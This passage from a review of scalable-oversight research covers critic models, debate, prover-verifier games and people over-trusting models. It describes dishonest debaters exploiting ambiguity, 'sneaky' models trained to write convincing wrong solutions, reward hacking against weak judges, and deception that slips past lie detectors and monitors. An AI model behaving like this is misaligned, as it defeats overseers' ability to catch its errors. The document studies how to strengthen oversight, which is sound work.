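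Canale also gives a mathematical reason to distrust trends from small models. If the effort needed to keep a model within a safety target is a sum of parts that grow at different rates, the slow-growing parts can dominate at first and the fast-growing ones later. For example, if the effort is 10*N* + *N*², where *N* is the model's size, doubling *N* from 1 to 2 multiplies the effort by about 2.2 (from 11 to 24), but doubling it from 100 to 200 multiplies the effort by about 3.8 (from 11,000 to 42,000). The lines in the four games might bend in a similar way outside the range that Engels and colleagues measured, though Canale's proof doesn't cover Elo ratings.

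Oversight doesn't always get harder as the overseen model grows. Canale cites a preprint in which the share of deception that escaped a lie detector fell from 34% to 14% as Llama 3 models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The trend held reliably only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies.

The most direct challenge to the model concerns the overseer's slope and comes from *The Oversight Gap* (2026), which tested nine language models as safety monitors. They had to notice a mismatch that a 20-line program can detect. When the mismatch was plainest, they were right 60.9% of the time on average, and the best reached only 70%. More capable models showed no detectable advantage, although a comparison of nine models could reveal only a strong one. When told what to compare, the models were right almost every time.

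That pattern fits the view that the hard part is knowing where to look. For such a task, a rating of general ability may not predict well how good a model is at oversight, and a single instruction may help more than several hundred Elo points. Weak models are also not necessarily good stand-ins for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between the two in its title, so a slope measured with weak models as overseers may be wrong for human overseers.

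## Can a weaker overseer be helped to see what it would miss?

A weaker overseer gains most from help it can check for itself, such as a quotation or a counterexample, and much less from help it lacks the skill to judge. Almost every test so far has used single answers, short programs or school mathematics, so nobody has shown that these methods expose a flaw like the one in the tutoring plan.

The methods rely mainly on the idea that an overseer who can't find a flaw may still confirm it when somebody points it out. Suppose a critic, usually a strong model, names the real flaw in a share *k* of flawed plans and invents a flaw in a share *j* of sound ones. The overseer finds nothing alone, but accepts a true criticism with probability *t* and an invented one with probability *u*. Then:

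catch rate = *k* × *t*

false-alarm rate = *j* × *u*

The overseer improves on the critic only by telling good criticisms from bad ones. If the critic names 70% of the real flaws and invents a flaw in 40% of sound plans, its balanced accuracy is 65%. An overseer who accepts 90% of the true criticisms and 20% of the invented ones raises this to 77.5%, with a catch rate of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. An overseer who accepts 90% of both lowers it to 63.5%.

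### Critics for computer code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written, and to explain each bug as if they had caught it in review. The programmers were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and CriticGPT learned to write the kind they preferred.

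The researchers tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made by itself. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for natural bugs. The natural set may make human reviewers look better than they are, because it contains only bugs that a human rater had already caught.

By 2024, people working alone were already the weaker reviewers on this task. They caught far fewer inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT, despite having a median of five years' experience programming in Python and spending about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because some didn't know the programming libraries involved.

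The models also invented many more problems than people did. CriticGPT manages this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest score:

score = predicted human rating + *λ* × number of passages criticised

A larger *λ* favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more imaginary ones and more trivial complaints. The researchers say they don't know which balance would be best for training a model.

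Teams of a person and CriticGPT did better on this trade-off. People who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs. They often deleted comments and less often added them, so they mostly filtered the model's comments, much like the selective overseer in the calculation above.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a much lower rating only 6% of the time. Part of this difference arises because the critic flagged only some of the answers, so it doesn't measure how much a critique helps a rater notice problems.

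McAleese and colleagues used short programs and did not investigate bugs spread over many lines, so their CriticGPT results are mostly about local errors. The summaries that Saunders and colleagues used with human readers were also short.

### When a critique helps a weak judge

Later work has narrowed down when a critique helps. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and then defend its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed.

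The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which averages the F1 for recognising correct answers and the F1 for recognising wrong ones. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of cases it got right.

| Author and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
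| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion rather than test it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that both conditions have to hold. The conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the results can't show which matters more. The first gain also depends on the instructions, since it shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

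Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers, reducing the share they accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. On the programming problems, a second model defending its own answer helped less than a critic. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit with fewer resources.

The three successful pairings were also the most capable, which is discouraging for relying on a very weak judge. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic might also expose a hidden causal assumption in a research proposal, a confound in an experiment or an inconsistency between sections, but they didn't test such cases. The tutoring plan's flaw is of this kind.

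### Debate when the judge can't see the evidence

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a form of debate in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. They hoped the truth would be easier to defend than a lie.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation as genuine if it matched the text. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

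| Help for the judge | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Two models debating | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate made up for most of the disadvantage of not being able to read it. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges of debates became more accurate, but judges who heard only one consultant became less accurate. This was because persuasiveness helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one.

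The judge in this experiment lacked information, which a debater can supply in a form that's easy to check. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that Khan's judges did even better with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. The gain may therefore have come more from retrieving evidence than from arguing about it.

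### Debate when the judge lacks ability

Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine sets of questions, including some where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. On questions about a hidden text, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest.

On the mathematics, logic and knowledge questions with no hidden text, debate still beat consultancy, but it's fairer to compare debate with a judge answering alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate than alone, Gemma 7B did worse, and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been chance. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) reports a separate tournament in which six of seven judges ranked four debating models in the same order, but the weakest judge couldn't tell them apart. A judge may need some minimum ability to benefit from debate.

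The researchers read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly. Twelve were logic puzzles, and the judge had made a logical error in 11 of those. Often the judge chose the wrong side even though the losing debater had correctly named the flaw in its opponent's argument.

These cases are the clearest evidence that a flaw can be hard to confirm even after somebody has named it. The judge can use a quotation just by reading it, but it can't use an objection to a logical step without following the logic. Similarly, a debater who pointed out that the schools had volunteered might have to explain selection bias to the council while the other debater argued that it didn't matter here.

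The other twelve debates came from a set of questions that invite false answers. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited it. In two more, it drew the judge's attention to only part of the question. An author defending a flawed plan could similarly draw a reviewer's attention to only the sample size.

These models are several generations old and none had been trained for debate, so the exact results matter less than the contrast between missing information and missing ability. Both studies asked judges to choose between two answers, not to find a flaw in a long piece of work.

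### Newer debates, with people and with training

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a larger experiment in which people did gain from debate. The 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. About half began with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but didn't improve among those who questioned a single model arguing for one answer.

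The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two claims. The researchers also report that corrected beliefs carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Model judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could also be due to chance. The contrast between people and models in the paper's title should be read with care, because these two models already knew most of the answers and had less to gain. They differed from the human judges in knowledge as well as reasoning.

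A weighted vote raised the accuracy of a group of human judges from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining model judges significantly improved their accuracy. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed in more varied panels, which fits the evidence that similar models share mistakes.

Debate can also provide a training signal for a model. The danger is *reward hacking*, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of giving better answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared three formats with a deliberately weakened judge. The judge stayed most reliable when it saw the answer, a critique and the author's rebuttal, and least reliable when it saw only the answer. Training with the weak judge and the rebuttal reached close to the same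 accuracy as training with a normal judge and no rebuttal.

This is consistent with the finding by Elasky and colleagues that rebuttals add nothing, because they measured judges' single verdicts on models that weren't learning from the result. They also warn against applying their finding to training. The training tests used mathematics problems, so they don't cover project-wide flaws either.

### Solutions written for a weaker checker

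Another approach is to change the work so that a weaker reviewer can follow it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first showed why this might be necessary. They trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers but not for clarity. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

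The researchers then trained a large author model against a much smaller reviewer, aiming for two properties:

- **Completeness.** The author writes correct solutions, and the reviewer accepts them.
- **Soundness.** The reviewer rejects every wrong solution that an author of the same kind could write.

Real models only approximate these. In each round, the reviewer first learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The author was then trained in two roles. It was rewarded for convincing correct solutions in the helpful role and for convincing wrong ones in the "sneaky" role. The next reviewer trained on examples from both roles.

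After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as they could judge the original model's, and the model writing the helpful solutions was much more accurate than at the start. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

Training worked when the reviewer had used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the author's computing power. When the reviewer had used a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the author ended up weak and hard to follow. When the reviewer was as large as the author, it stopped becoming harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a reviewer can be too weak to check anything, and that an author can predict the mistakes of a reviewer too similar to itself. They acknowledge that poor training settings could also explain both failures.

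*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy. One model solves the problem, and another, the "translator", learns to rewrite the finished solution in a form that a reviewer can check. The solver stays accurate because it doesn't change. The rewritten solutions looked clearer, but the researchers left tests with human readers for later.

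Legibility training has been tested only on short, mostly local errors. As the sneaky author improved, its wrong solutions became mostly sound, with one small mistake, such as an equation that didn't match the words of the problem. Clearer sentences wouldn't help with the tutoring plan, which is already easy to read. Requiring the author to state why each conclusion follows would be more useful. The plan would then need a sentence such as "without tutoring, the two groups of schools would have scored the same", which a reviewer could question.

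### Trusting a model that is usually right

An overseer may ignore good help because it already believes the author. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question a language model and knew it was right most of the time. The model's first answer was wrong on exactly one of each person's four questions.

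Without help, people were right 55% of the time. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer. Of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, people ended up with the right answer on only 72. In 20 of those cases, the model had changed its answer during the conversation. In another 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, the person caught the mistake by drawing out a contradiction or piecing together the answer through probing.

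Half of the participants also saw the model's best argument for each of the two answers. They moved less towards the model's choice and did better when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Seeing both arguments seems to have made people trust the model less even when it was right.

In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people helped by a model outperformed both the model and people alone. They think part of that success came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest. This strategy will stop working when the model knows everything its overseer does.

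Persuasion by one side makes the problem worse. In Kenton's experiments, a consultant that had chosen its own answer convinced the judge as often when the answer was wrong as when it was right. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), an earlier study with human judges traced many of the judges' errors to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that model judges of claims about Covid and the climate improved more with a truthful consultant than with a debate, but did much worse when the consultant was confidently wrong. Debate was safer, especially for the weaker judge.

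All of these experiments used questions with known answers. In the tutoring example, the risk is that the council asks the model that wrote the plan whether the comparison is fair, receives a fluent defence and becomes more confident.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

Even an honest, capable critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in debates where an author splits a large claim into smaller ones and the critic picks one to examine more closely.

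*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses Barnes's example of prime numbers. An author could argue that 8,051 is prime by claiming that it has no factor from 2 to 22, none from 23 to 45, none from 46 to 67 and none from 68 to 89. The last claim is false because 83 is a factor, and a critic can quickly discover this. For a thousand-digit number, a quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Both sides may then know that one of the author's claims is false, while neither can work out which.

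If the author makes ten claims and only one is false, a critic who has to guess will pick the false one 10% of the time. If two more rounds each split the chosen claim into ten, the critic's chance of reaching the error falls to one in a thousand. The judge can't reject an argument whenever a critic says it contains an error without locating it, because a dishonest critic could then defeat any sound argument that was long enough.

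*Prover-estimator debate* has the critic estimate the probability that each claim is true, for example 90% for each of the ten, instead of choosing the false one. The author can win only by showing that one of these estimates is wrong. An author who doesn't know where the error is can't do that, and the estimates then give the conclusion only weak support, because it needs all ten claims to be true. An author with a sound argument can defend a claim by breaking it down further.

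This reply is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, not an experiment with language models. It also assumes that small errors in the probabilities don't change the answer to the main question. That's a serious restriction for a proof with hundreds of steps, because the proof fails if any step fails.

An obfuscated argument has a conclusion known to be false, and the difficulty is finding the one false part. The tutoring plan presents almost the reverse problem. Its only false part is the budget total, so a debate that examined the parts one at a time could end with the sum corrected and the study approved. The debate would expose the fatal flaw only if the list of claims included the assumption that the schools would have scored the same without tutoring. An author who had overlooked that assumption wouldn't list it, so the critic would need to be free to add claims.
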